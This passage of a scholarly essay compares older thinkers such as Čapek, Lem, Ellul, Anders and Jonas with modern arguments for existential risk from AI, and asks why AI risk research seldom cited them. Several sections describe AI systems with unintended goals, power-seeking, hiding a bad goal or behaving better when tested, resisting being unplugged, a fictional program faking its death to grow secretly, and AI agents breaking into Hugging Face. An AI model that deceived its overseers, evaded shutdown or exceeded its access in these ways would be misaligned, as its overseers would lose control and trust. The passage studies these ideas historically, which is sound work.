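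Ellul's argument sounds similar to Čapek's, but Ellul thought efficiency itself drives people on, with or without a rival. A treaty that every state signed and kept would have saved the continents in Čapek's novel. Ellul would have expected the signatories to carry on developing the technology, since it would still be the most efficient method available. People who now want governments to agree on limits for AI are therefore relying on Čapek's version of the argument.

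Berdyaev's argument comes closer to today's case but still does not match it. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he imagined machines that no longer need people. But he thought people lose control for spiritual reasons, and that in the right relation to God they could keep both their machines and their freedom. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that even such people would lose their influence once nobody needed their labour or taxes.

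Alfvén also gives the same reason as Kulveit and colleagues. In his novel, which is at least half a joke, people lose their influence once nobody needs their work, and the loss lasts because the machines can run without them. He says little about how states raise money, which matters a good deal in the modern version, but his argument is otherwise the closest match in this comparison.

### Did anyone describe a machine with the wrong goal?

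AI researchers now distinguish two ways a system can end up with a goal its makers did not intend, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives examples of both. In the first, the makers reward the wrong thing. One program, rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. In the second, the reward is right, but the system learns a goal that matches it only during training. A program that learned to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

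Lem described the first kind of failure in "The Twenty-fourth Voyage", a 1950s story collected in *The Star Diaries*. The inhabitants of a planet give all power to a machine so that it will establish harmony and prevent mass unemployment. It turns them into shiny discs and arranges the discs in pleasant patterns. The machine acts without malice and does what they asked. A modern example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Thorstad quotes, has the same structure. A system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone on Earth tumours to speed up the trials.

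Lem's story states this half of step 3 and uses it to reach the same conclusion as today's case for AI risk, since the planet's population is gone. It does so as a comedy, mocking a society that would rather build such a machine than feed its unemployed.

Nobody in the table seems to have described the other failure, where training goes well but leaves the machine with the wrong goal. This would have been hard to foresee before anyone trained machines on a large scale. Lem came close in *Summa Technologiae*, which discusses black boxes that nobody designed, but he seems not to have asked whether a box that had behaved well so far might be doing so for the wrong reason. Golem XIV, his military computer that loses interest in war, does have a goal its makers did not intend, but Lem attributes this to its great intelligence, and the computer harms nobody.

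In *R.U.R.*, Čapek happened on an argument closer to today's case for AI risk. The company gives its robots pain nerves to stop them breaking their fingers, and one robot becomes afraid of the stamping mill. A sensible commercial change to the design has produced a goal nobody intended. Čapek then weakens the parallel by having Gall, a company scientist, raise the robots' irritability on purpose.

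Lem's black box also matches only part of the claim that we cannot check whether an AI system has a bad goal. Thorstad lists two obstacles: advanced systems are hard to interpret, and a system with a bad goal may have a reason to hide it. Lem described the first obstacle well, but his box has nothing to hide and publishes all its plans, so his argument does not cover a system that behaves better when it recognises a test.

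### The premise that none of them had

Most modern authors rely on instrumental convergence to connect a wrong goal with the loss of human control. No text in the table contains this premise in general form. Thorstad attacks it by pointing out that it covers several claims of very different strength. It is easy to believe that power would help many agents achieve their goals, but harder to show that those agents will actually pursue it. The argument also requires that they pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

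He adds that recent systems understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligence curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave the correct moral reasons. This is a fair objection to Russell's example and to Lem's shiny discs, which both involve a machine that takes its instructions literally because it doesn't understand what people mean. GPT-4o's answer is weaker evidence about what a system will do when nobody is asking, since the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 could presumably also have explained why breaking in is wrong.

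Thorstad's objection does not apply to Dneprov's crabs, because they have neither goals nor scruples to weigh against them. They kill Cookling because selection favours crabs that find metal. The same process could remove scruples from machines that started out with them. If one program in a million takes whatever resources it can reach and therefore leaves twice as many copies as the others, its descendants will outnumber the rest after twenty generations, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

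This argument differs from the one about misalignment in training. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks defends a modern version of it, since he thinks natural selection will make AI systems selfish. The philosopher Maarten Boudry recounts in *The selfish machine* that Hendrycks's paper confirmed his worst fears, so he set out to refute it with a colleague, Simon Friederich. Their main reply is that people can guide selection. Breeders made dogs docile, and companies can likewise choose which systems to copy, although the two philosophers agree that systems reproducing without supervision would be dangerous. In Dneprov's story, too, the trouble starts when Cookling stops choosing and lets the crabs fight each other.

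The harm without malice in Dneprov's story therefore matches the argument from selection rather than Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They argue that a machine takes people's resources because it wants something, whereas only the two men on Dneprov's island want anything.

### When nobody can learn from the mistake

Apart from Huzar, Jonas is the clearest source for the claim that trial and error fails when the first serious error may be the last. Modern authors use the claim in the same way, to argue that a safety method for very capable AI has to work before anyone can find out whether it does. His argument matches step 5 on this point.

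He would have accepted only part of today's case, though. He denied that machines have purposes, so he would have rejected claims about what a machine wants. He could still have accepted that a machine might kill everyone, but he would have held the people who launched it responsible and looked for the error in their decision to launch it.

### The species or its humanity

Berdyaev, Anders, Ellul and Nishitani feared at least as much for what makes people human as for their survival. Bostrom's original definition of existential risk has a different emphasis. It covers the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", so machines that replaced us and flourished might not count as a catastrophe. Thorstad mentions people who hold that our replacements might be wiser and more numerous, but Jonas and Berdyaev would still see our replacement as a catastrophe.

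The fullest comparison of the two traditions is Hecker's Cambridge dissertation, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), which sets existential risk research beside the work of Heidegger, Anders and Arendt. Hecker concludes that the three philosophers saw the same transformation as today's researchers, but tried to understand it rather than act on it. Hecker's main objection is that the researchers want to save humanity with a way of thinking that gives them no way to define it. If technology can change everything about people, nothing in particular is left to protect. Bostrom and others hope that a benevolent superintelligence would end the period of danger, but the people it rescued might no longer be human, so saving humanity would require humanity to end itself.

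In *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods make the related complaint that Bostrom treats mortality as one more problem to solve, by becoming posthuman. A reviewer in Public Discourse (2026) thinks AI and transhumanism have widened the question of whether human beings should continue to exist, which Anders raised about the bomb.

The charge is strong against plans for the distant future but much weaker against the wish to prevent everyone's death this century, because a doctor can save a patient without defining what a person is. Hecker anticipates this reply and calls it a red herring, arguing that technology is already changing what people value. That may well be true, but it is not a reason to let people die.

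AI researchers could learn from the older writers to say which outcomes they would count as success. Kulveit and colleagues do this by counting a rich but powerless humanity as a loss. Many other AI researchers would still refuse to treat human nature as fixed. The older writers could have learned from AI researchers to argue for each catastrophe separately. Anders wrote about television and the hydrogen bomb in one book, and a reader who disagrees with him about television may stop reading before the part about the bomb. He would have answered that the same blindness lies behind both.

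### One machine or all of technology

The AI risk argument concerns a particular kind of system, whereas Ellul and Anders thought it was a mistake to look at any system by itself. An essay from the Hannah Arendt Center quotes Anders's view that no individual device exists, because each is only a screw in a larger apparatus. When he said this at a conference, someone objected that people can always switch their devices off or not buy them. Anders replied that abstaining changes nothing, because the abstainer still lives, like everyone else, in the world the devices have made.

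Legal scholars now discuss the same objection about AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a section headed "Why can't we just unplug it?" The usual answer today is that a capable system would see the attempt coming, or would already have copied itself elsewhere. Anders's answer does not require the machine to be intelligent. The two arguments do not match, because they reach the same conclusion from different premises. But they support each other, since both reasons could apply to the same system.

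When Ellul called technique autonomous, he meant that a whole civilisation's methods develop in a direction that nobody chose. This differs from both senses of the word that Spiegel (2024) distinguishes in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers call a machine, such as a car or a weapon, autonomous if it works without direct human intervention, whereas philosophers call a being autonomous if it sets its own laws. Ellul's use of the word therefore does not mean that he was making an argument about autonomous machines.

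Trimble thinks people today frame the debate badly. He objects to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's description of AI as an alien intelligence that we have just encountered, because people "designed, financed, and sold" it. He says Berdyaev would have asked who is doing this and why. That question is the best reason to read Berdyaev now. Trimble also objects to Harari's description on the grounds that we know just about everything about AI and have utter control over its future. That claim was doubtful in 2023, and no laboratory would endorse it today.

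AI researchers could learn from Ellul to look at the firms, armies and hospitals that will depend on a system before they ask how to shut it down. They would rightly reject his refusal to rank technologies, because a theory that treats a vocational guidance office and a hydrogen bomb as parts of one problem gives a government no way to decide what to stop first. Ellul would have rejected a ban on one kind of system, because he would have seen the inspectors, licences and monitoring software as more technique.

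### Five per cent or a duty

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the case into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones held. He multiplied them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

This was his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, which he raised to above 10% a year later. The third number, 40%, is the probability that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive. Changing it to 80% would double the result, so two people using this method can at least see where they disagree.

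Jonas told people to treat a doubtful but seriously possible catastrophe as if it were certain when humanity itself was at stake. He would not have needed to multiply probabilities, because under his rule 5% and 0.5% lead to the same decision. His rule also changes which objections matter. Thorstad argues that nobody has established the claim about power-seeking. If he is right, someone who works with probabilities should lower their estimate, but a follower of Jonas could accept his whole argument and still oppose building the system, because an unproven danger is still possible. To persuade a follower of Jonas, Thorstad would have to show that the catastrophe is not a serious possibility, which is much harder and which he does not attempt.

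Something like this duty still exists in law as the precautionary principle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* applies the principle to AI and asks whether states have an international obligation to regulate it.

Carlsmith's readers could learn from Jonas that multiplying six guessed probabilities gives a weak basis for gambling with other people's lives, and that the builders should carry the burden of proof. They would reject his rule as it stands, because it cannot rank two dangers that are both possible. A duty to be afraid also depends on the facts. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, gives the example of a child whose fear does not fit the situation because there are no monsters under the bed. Someone has to check whether the danger is real, and that is most of what a probability estimate does.

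### Future lives or an obligation

Bostrom cares about extinction because of the number of people who could live. An essay from global dis:connect, a research centre in Munich, quotes his best-known calculation critically. He values a cut in existential risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10<sup>−20</sup>) at a hundred billion times a billion lives (10<sup>20</sup>). He must therefore expect the future to hold about 10<sup>40</sup> lives, very few of which could be lived on Earth.

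Jonas thought there must be people because only people can take responsibility, and this obligation would be just as strong if humanity could never number more than a few million. *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) proposes combining Jonas's obligation with the British philosopher Derek Parfit's reasoning about future people. The combination works for the claim that extinction is terrible, but not for deciding what to do next.

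Jonas would have been satisfied if humanity stayed on Earth, stopped developing new technology and lived quietly for a million years. But Hecker notes that researchers in this field consider a permanent end to technological development an existential catastrophe, because it would destroy most of humanity's potential. Bostrom's arithmetic implies that the quiet million years would waste almost all of that potential. A person who counts lives also has a reason to accept some risk for the sake of a larger future, but Jonas forbade taking such risks.

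Researchers on AI risk could use Jonas as a backup if their appeal to future lives fails. Thorstad lists a view on which adding happy people does not make the world better, and anyone who holds it can dismiss the prospect of 10<sup>40</sup> more. That view does not undermine Jonas's obligation to preserve humanity, which never depended on adding happy people. The researchers would probably reject his account of where the obligation comes from, which even sympathetic readers find obscure. Jonas could have learned from them that the size of the loss matters. Without numbers of some kind, he could not say whether a one-in-a-million risk deserves the same sacrifice as a one-in-ten risk. He would have replied that people who start assigning a value to humanity usually end up trading it away.

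### Conversion, refusal or engineering

Most AI risk researchers want better training methods, tests and laws. Berdyaev wanted spiritual change, Nishitani wanted an end to craving, Anders wanted people to strengthen their imagination, and Grothendieck wanted scientists to stop doing research.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI, supports Berdyaev's spiritual remedy. It quotes his view that shifting responsibility from people to machines is unworthy, and adds that the challenges of a technological society are "ultimately spiritual in nature". The note takes existential risk from AI seriously but treats malicious use as more pressing. It also asks governments to ban weapons that choose their own targets, a measure that does not depend on spiritual change. In *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019), Elke Schwarz recommends Anders's exercises in moral imagination, arguing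 that without such practice people will lose the capacity for responsibility as machines take over more of their judgements.

The engineers could learn that a safeguard works only if somebody uses it even when doing so means giving something up. The managers in *R.U.R.* had an excellent safeguard, but they voted to sell it. The engineers would reject the idea that character can replace a working method, because responsible people who cannot tell what their system's goals are will still not know what it is about to do. The moralists might learn from the ozone treaty that a law needs only enough governments to sign it and doesn't require changing people's hearts one by one, though Berdyaev would have thought that the law treats a symptom.

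Heidegger distrusted practical remedies more than any of the other thinkers here. As Hecker explains, he thought that any action within the technological outlook only deepens the danger, and that even concern for the survival of the species expresses a wish for mastery. On that view, people who fear a machine can respond only by thinking differently, whereas his former student Anders spent three decades campaigning.

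## Why did AI risk research take so little from them?

The founders of AI risk research read little old work in any language, and they could usually find similar ideas in newer English books. They neglected Norbert Wiener about as much as they did Anders and Lem, even though he was American and had stated the central problem in the journal *Science*. Late translation and censorship explain a few of the omissions, and early researchers' enthusiasm for technology may explain a few more.

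### One entry in 257

Bostrom cited 104 works in his 2002 paper on existential risk, but none by Anders, Jonas or Sakharov. All three would have been relevant, since the paper deals with every kind of threat to humanity's future. Fifteen of the works are wholly or partly by Bostrom himself, and eight are wholly or partly by the economist Robin Hanson. He also cited fiction, including *On the Beach*, *Dr. Strangelove* and *Brave New World*.

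Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* came out in 2008 and was for years a standard statement of the case that AI could be dangerous. The 36 references in an August 2006 draft include *The Matrix* and a robot story by Isaac Asimov, but nothing by these thinkers from outside the English-speaking world.

Two lists from 2012 were meant to collect older work. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) gives a timeline of new ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, from Samuel Butler in 1863 to 1993. At the time, Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which Yudkowsky had co-founded. Of his 35 references, only Čapek's *R.U.R.* was not written in English. The other list, *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, has 82 entries, all in English, and does not include Čapek.

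Of the 257 entries in the four lists, counting repeats, only *R.U.R.* is by one of these thinkers. Some of the omissions are reasonable. The bibliography's compilers wanted extended analyses of AI risk, which rules out most of Ellul and Anders but not Lem's chapter on machines that run an economy.

Wiener is also missing from all four lists, though he wrote in English, taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was famous. Anyone who attributes the other thinkers' absence to their being foreign also has to explain his. Only eight of the bibliography's 82 entries date from before 1990, and four of those are by I. J. Good. A writer from the 1950s or 1960s therefore had a poor chance of being included, whatever language he wrote in.

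Historians of the field have looked further back, but often to familiar sources. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace its prehistory through novelists and worried scientists. They include several French and German storytellers, among them Jules Verne, but none of the thinkers this report covers. Their account of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto omits Yukawa, and their account of nuclear winter mentions the American astronomer Carl Sagan but not the Moscow modellers. They also call a 1979 book by Asimov the first book-length non-fiction treatment of possible existential catastrophes, although Huzar had published one in 1855.

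Moynihan's short history includes Jonas but not the others. Torres's much longer book, *Human Extinction* (2023), discusses Anders and Jonas. The history that AI researchers are most likely to come across is probably pedrochaves's *History of AI Risk Thought*, on the Alignment Forum's wiki, which starts with Butler and moves on to Čapek. It summarises Muehlhauser's work and isn't based on a separate search.

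### What did get through

Čapek's play *R.U.R.* spread the word "robot", which his brother Josef had suggested, around the world within a few years. His account of why manufacturers and governments could not stop buying robots did not spread with it. Asimov, whom Yudkowsky cited, built a career on robots but thought the play was terribly bad, and he wrote his stories partly to get away from plots in which robots destroy their makers.

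Jonas influenced law, but it is easy to exaggerate how much. West German officials were already using *Vorsorge* (precaution) as a principle of environmental policy in the early 1970s, several years before his book. He gave the principle a philosophical defence and a large readership, and it entered the Maastricht Treaty in 1992. Bostrom discussed it in a footnote in 2002, citing a handbook and an article in *Science*. He accepted what he called its core wisdom, but warned that stronger versions, such as those about who bears the burden of proof, easily become too simple. Jonas held one of those stronger versions. Bostrom had therefore read about a later form of Jonas's idea and rejected the part Jonas cared about most, apparently without knowing or needing to know where it came from.

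Ellul's ideas arrived through his admirer Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who killed three people with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. The *Washington Post* printed Kaczynski's manifesto in September 1995. The political theorist Sean Fleming has shown that it combines Ellul's ideas with those of the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted a long passage from Kaczynski's manifesto in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In it, Kaczynski argues that people may drift into depending on machines' decisions until switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Bill Joy read the passage in an advance copy of the book and found it persuasive before he discovered who had written it. He quoted it in an April 2000 *Wired* article that urged people to give up certain kinds of research. Bostrom cited Kurzweil's book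 and Joy's article in 2002, but not Ellul.

It is hard to say how much of Ellul's thought remains in the passage. It is about machines that make decisions, which hardly interested him, and it reads more like Alfvén. But the claim that dependence removes the choice without anybody having decided to give it up does sound like Ellul.

Alfvén came closest to a direct connection. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in 1993 that machines cleverer than people would soon end the human era, and all four lists include his essay. A list of sources posted under his name, Vinge (2010), in *Bibliography of the Singularity*, begins with Alfvén's novel *The Tale of the Big Computer*, though only because the list is alphabetical. This appears to be the source list from the 1993 essay. If so, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser all used an essay that listed the novel as a source, but none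 of them cited the novel. Its inclusion does not show what Vinge took from it, if anything.

### Did they come too late in English?

Late translation is the obvious explanation, and it can be checked against dates.

| Work | Original | English | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakharov, *Reflections* | 1968 | 1968 | 0 |
| Berdyaev, "Man and Machine" | 1933 | 1934 | 1 |
| Alfvén, *The Tale of the Big Computer* | 1966 | 1968 | 2 |
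| Čapek, *R.U.R.* | 1920 | 1923 | 3 |
| Jaspers, *The Future of Mankind* | 1958 | 1961 | 3 |
| Jonas, *The Imperative of Responsibility* | 1979 | 1984 | 5 |
| Ellul, *The Technological Society* | 1954 | 1964 | 10 |
| Nishitani, *Religion and Nothingness* | 1961 | 1982 | 21 |
| Lem, *Summa Technologiae* | 1964 | 2013 | 49 |
| Anders, *The Obsolescence of Man*, volume I | 1956 | around the turn of 2026 | about 70 |

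The median delay before English translation is four years. Eight of the ten works were available in English before Bostrom wrote his 2002 paper, but only one of those eight appears in any of the four lists, so late translation cannot explain why the other seven are missing.

The language barrier explains Lem's absence well. All four lists date from before the English translation of *Summa*, so a reader without Polish, Russian or German could not easily have found the chapter on black boxes. Kozera (2021), a Polish article on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, is some evidence that language mattered, because it cites Lem on the difficulty of forecasting technology, a natural comparison for someone who grew up with his books. But *The Invincible*, *The Star Diaries* and *Golem XIV* were all available in English by 1984, and the lists omit them too.

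A lack of translations explains the neglect of Anders less well than the table suggests. The American magazine *Dissent* printed his "Reflections on the H Bomb" in 1956, the year the German book came out, and his letters to Claude Eatherly appeared in English in 1961 with a preface by Bertrand Russell. Those texts contain much of what he had to say about the bomb. They include little of his wider theory of machines, and readers of English had to wait seventy years for the whole argument.

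Some of Jonas's work needed no translation. He wrote his 1953 critique of cybernetics and his 1972 lecture in English and published both in the United States.

The language explanation fits Bostrom poorly. He is Swedish, and his 2002 paper cites Schopenhauer's main work in German and a Swedish report on attitudes to the risks of radiation research. He could have read Alfvén and von Wright, who both wrote in Swedish for a general audience.

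### Did governments keep them quiet?

Censorship and secrecy suppressed some arguments. Nobody in the West could read the 1954 draft by Kurchatov and his colleagues until the Soviet archives opened. Wang Lixiong could not publish *Yellow Peril* in mainland China, and Soviet readers learned almost nothing about their own scientists' work on nuclear winter.

But Soviet attempts to suppress Sakharov's essay, the most famous Soviet dissident text, helped make it a bestseller abroad, and he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. The censors allowed Dneprov's crab story, and an American magazine printed it in the 1960s. Aleksandrov presented his climate model to the US Senate. None of these three men appears in the four lists either. And no government prevented Anders, Ellul, Jonas, Alfvén or von Wright from publishing.

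Secrecy therefore explains the neglect of only a few documents, most of which would have added to the evidence about nuclear war. It does little to explain why people writing about AI ignored books that any large American library held.

### The quarrel between two kinds of philosophy

English-speaking philosophers in the twentieth century mostly belonged to the analytic tradition, which emphasizes explicit premises, logic and small, well-defined questions. They tended to distrust "continental" philosophers such as Heidegger, who wrote about history and existence in their own terminology. Bostrom trained in the analytic tradition, and his 2002 paper follows its methods by defining a term, dividing the subject into types and arguing about probabilities. A reader with this training would find Anders frustrating and Nishitani nearly unreadable.

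The divide does help explain why Anders, Jonas and Nishitani are missing, since all three had studied with Heidegger. It may also explain why nobody picked up Jonas's argument against gambling with humanity. The argument is clear and can stand alone, but it appears in a book whose other chapters try to find purposes in nature.

The divide between analytic and continental philosophy cannot fully explain the neglect. The field also ignored von Wright, a leading analytic philosopher whose work founded the modern logic of obligation. His remarks on extinction were easy to miss because they were brief, came late and led to no research programme, not because of his philosophical style. Nor does the divide apply to Čapek, Lem, Dneprov or Alfvén, who were storytellers. Bostrom also cites Schopenhauer, whom few analytic philosophers would claim as one of their own.

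### A field founded by enthusiasts

Beard and Torres date the start of existential risk studies as a unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, and trace its origins to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The New Yorker's profile *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reports that Bostrom came across the ideas behind *Superintelligence* about two decades earlier, when he became a transhumanist. According to Muehlhauser, many of the ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed in public first came up on the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group. The list started in 1991.

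The AI risk movement had its own intellectual ancestors. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, introduces the subject with Good's 1965 proposal that machines would improve themselves, then names Vinge and Kurzweil. A programmer who joined the mailing list in the 1990s would have heard of all three within weeks but might never have heard of Jonas.

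Transhumanism also shaped what counted as a disaster. According to Beard and Torres, Bostrom divided disasters into four categories in 2002. He reserved "bangs" for sudden extinction and defined the other three by whether humanity fails to reach a posthuman stage or reaches one that goes wrong. Jonas and Berdyaev feared the posthuman stage itself, a worry that fit none of Bostrom's categories.

Yudkowsky made the most serious version of the enthusiasts' argument. He argued that humanity could survive for a million years only if people cut the yearly risk of catastrophe almost to zero, and that human institutions have never been nearly that reliable. Even a 50% chance of lasting that long requires an average yearly risk below about one in 1.4 million. He concluded that people would need something smarter than themselves, so AI was both the greatest danger and the way out of danger. Grothendieck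 looked at the same kind of institutional record and instead told scientists to stop work.

Hostility to technology does not, as a general rule, explain why the field excluded the older writers. Butler called for the destruction of every machine, yet he comes first in both of the 2012 lists. Joy wanted researchers to abandon whole subjects, and Bostrom still cited him. The lists omit Lem, who was fascinated by the idea that people might redesign their own bodies, and Alfvén, whose narrator is eager for the computers to take over.

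The social explanation is more convincing than the ideological one. The founders cited people they knew, or writers those people had read. Ellul's and Jonas's hostility to technology may have mattered later, by discouraging people who had started reading them. Reference lists can't show whether this happened, because they don't record books that someone started and abandoned.

### Nothing to work on

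Good's work leaves researchers with a question they can study, which is how fast a self-improving machine would improve, while Ellul's leaves the impression that any solution would be more technique. Beard and Torres explain that early researchers on existential risk sorted dangers by cause, traced how each cause might lead to catastrophe, and looked for a place to break the chain. That method suits asteroids and engineered viruses, but not a whole civilisation's preference for efficiency or a failure of the imagination.

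One reader of Muehlhauser's timeline objected that finding out who first had an idea did not seem to help much in working out what to do now. Muehlhauser replied that the history gives a more accurate picture of how the ideas developed and could reduce hero worship. He added that there had been a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that he had not met elsewhere, but he had found none.

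He had hardly looked where it was most likely to happen, since a single Czech play is a small sample of what people had written outside English. He also mentioned the benefit of learning how often people reach these conclusions independently, and writers in other languages would have been more useful for that than those writing in English. Good and Turing had worked together, so their agreement is weak evidence of independent discovery. If a Swedish physicist and the Polish novelist Lem reached similar conclusions with less contact, that would be better evidence, although Lem had at least read Wiener.

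Berdyaev and Tanabe offered no research tasks, which is a fair reason for passing over them. But that reason doesn't apply to the Moscow group, whose climate model gave results that scientists could check and correct. Nor does it explain why Butler, who proposed no research either, was not passed over. Lem's regulator of the economy, which arrives by chance at a harmful correlation while obeying all its rules, would also have made a good research problem.

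### The same ideas in English

Readers of English who missed the foreign version of an idea could usually find the same idea in English. Muehlhauser's timeline shows which ideas AI risk researchers thought they already had.

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), an American story slightly older than Lem's, resembles his tale of a machine that imposes harmony by turning people into discs. In Williamson's story, machines built to serve people and guard them from harm end up controlling every part of life, and lobotomise anyone who resists. On competition between states, Muehlhauser cites a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that a country which kept information from its machine would get worse decisions, while one that told it everything would effectively have handed over the government. Competition with rival countries would force the choice. Cade's book, published the same year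 as Alfvén's, therefore has much of Alfvén's plot, but explains it by rivalry between states, as Čapek did.

The philosophers had English-speaking counterparts too. In 1984, the year Jonas's book came out in English, Derek Parfit argued that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99% of people, and his argument became the standard reference. Yudkowsky wrote a second chapter for the same 2008 volume, about biases in judging large risks. It covers much of what Anders meant by the limits of feeling, but supports it with data, including the experiment on birds drowning in oil ponds. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) argues that people owe it to past generations to keep humanity going, as Tanabe's philosophy implies, but Ord took the idea from Edmund Burke.

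English-language fiction even supplied the idea of a machine that hides its aims in order to keep them, which none of the older foreign writers seems to have described. In Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program learns to protect itself and gather resources, then fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

This explanation fits more of the cases than any other, and it also covers Wiener, whose point later authors could get from Good. But almost any idea has an English equivalent if the standard is loose enough, so the explanation risks being true whatever the lists contained. It also doesn't explain why nobody knew about the older writers, only why nobody needed them.

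The substitutes were not always equivalent. In 1970, Good considered what would happen if machines outlived humanity, which Berdyaev had described as an empty planet with the radio still playing. Good thought such a world would be pointless if the machines were not conscious, and gave it a value of zero. He concluded that it would still be better than many human societies, whose misery put them below zero. Berdyaev thought it was the worst thing that could happen, so anyone who got the scenario from Good also got a different judgement of it.

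The slow loss of control is a more awkward case, because the field neglected it when writers both inside and outside the English-speaking world raised it. The idea was available in English from Alfvén in 1968 and from Joy in 2000, yet Kulveit and colleagues still thought in 2025 that they had to argue for it at length. Researchers preferred to study a single machine that seizes power, probably because that problem is better defined.

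### Too narrow a field?

Some of the field's own members thought the problem lay in its basic assumptions as well as its reading habits. Cremer and Kemp, who worked at two of its main institutes, in Oxford and Cambridge, argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the field rested on a "techno-utopian approach" with three parts: transhumanism, the wish to create as much total well-being as possible, and the belief that effects on the distant future should often decide what people do today.

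Few people hold all three views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured judging acts by their consequences, and the share who want to maximise total well-being must be smaller. Men gave 90% of the 760 responses to a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association. Cremer and Kemp worry that a small group's values affect which dangers it studies and which remedies it accepts, when the results concern everybody. They do not claim that a view is false because it is unusual. They want researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from how bad that would be, and to let the public have more say.

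They also point to the influence of Bostrom's definitions. By May 2021, his papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper with a different framework had 24. Bostrom's papers were older, but they still averaged about 39 citations per paper per year, compared with 8 for the 2018 paper. Funding followed a similar pattern. One foundation, Open Philanthropy, had by then given $196 million to work on possible risks from AI.

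Defenders of the field have mostly replied that the case for preventing extinction does not depend on the disputed philosophy. Ord had already offered several other moral grounds for it, including duties to past generations and the virtues of a civilisation. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that people who think AI may kill them and their children need no theory about the distant future. In 2023 Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that the cost–benefit analysis governments use to decide whether to build a road, which counts the lives of people now living, already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes.

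Those replies are good on policy, but they also partly support the criticism, because if most of the case never needed transhumanism, the field had no reason to build its definitions around it. Cremer and Kemp had anticipated Ord's reply. They accepted that many moral theories give reasons to worry about extinction, but denied that these theories also support putting the distant future first. Jonas, for example, thought extinction the worst possible outcome but had no interest in humanity filling the galaxy. Citing him would have made the field look less like the project of one school.

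Narrow values may explain why Jonas, Ellul and Berdyaev are missing from AI risk research, but they cannot explain the absence of Wiener, who shared the field's worry about machines that pursue the wrong purpose.

### Anders comes back

Anders is getting more attention in English now than at any time since his letters to Eatherly. The political theorist Elke Schwarz applied his ideas to Silicon Valley in 2019, and in 2024 *The Brooklyn Rail* ran an essay whose title puns on his name. The first volume of *The Obsolescence of Man* finally has an official English edition. AI is an obvious reason for the interest, since he wrote about people who feel inferior to what they have made.

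So far his new readers are mainly political theorists, critics and religious writers, much like his earlier readers. His case will test the translation theory again. If the lack of an English edition kept AI researchers away, they should begin to cite him over the next few years. Lem's example suggests they may not. The *Summa* had been in English for thirteen years when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out, but the report still named Turing, Good and Wiener as the early thinkers on losing control of machines.
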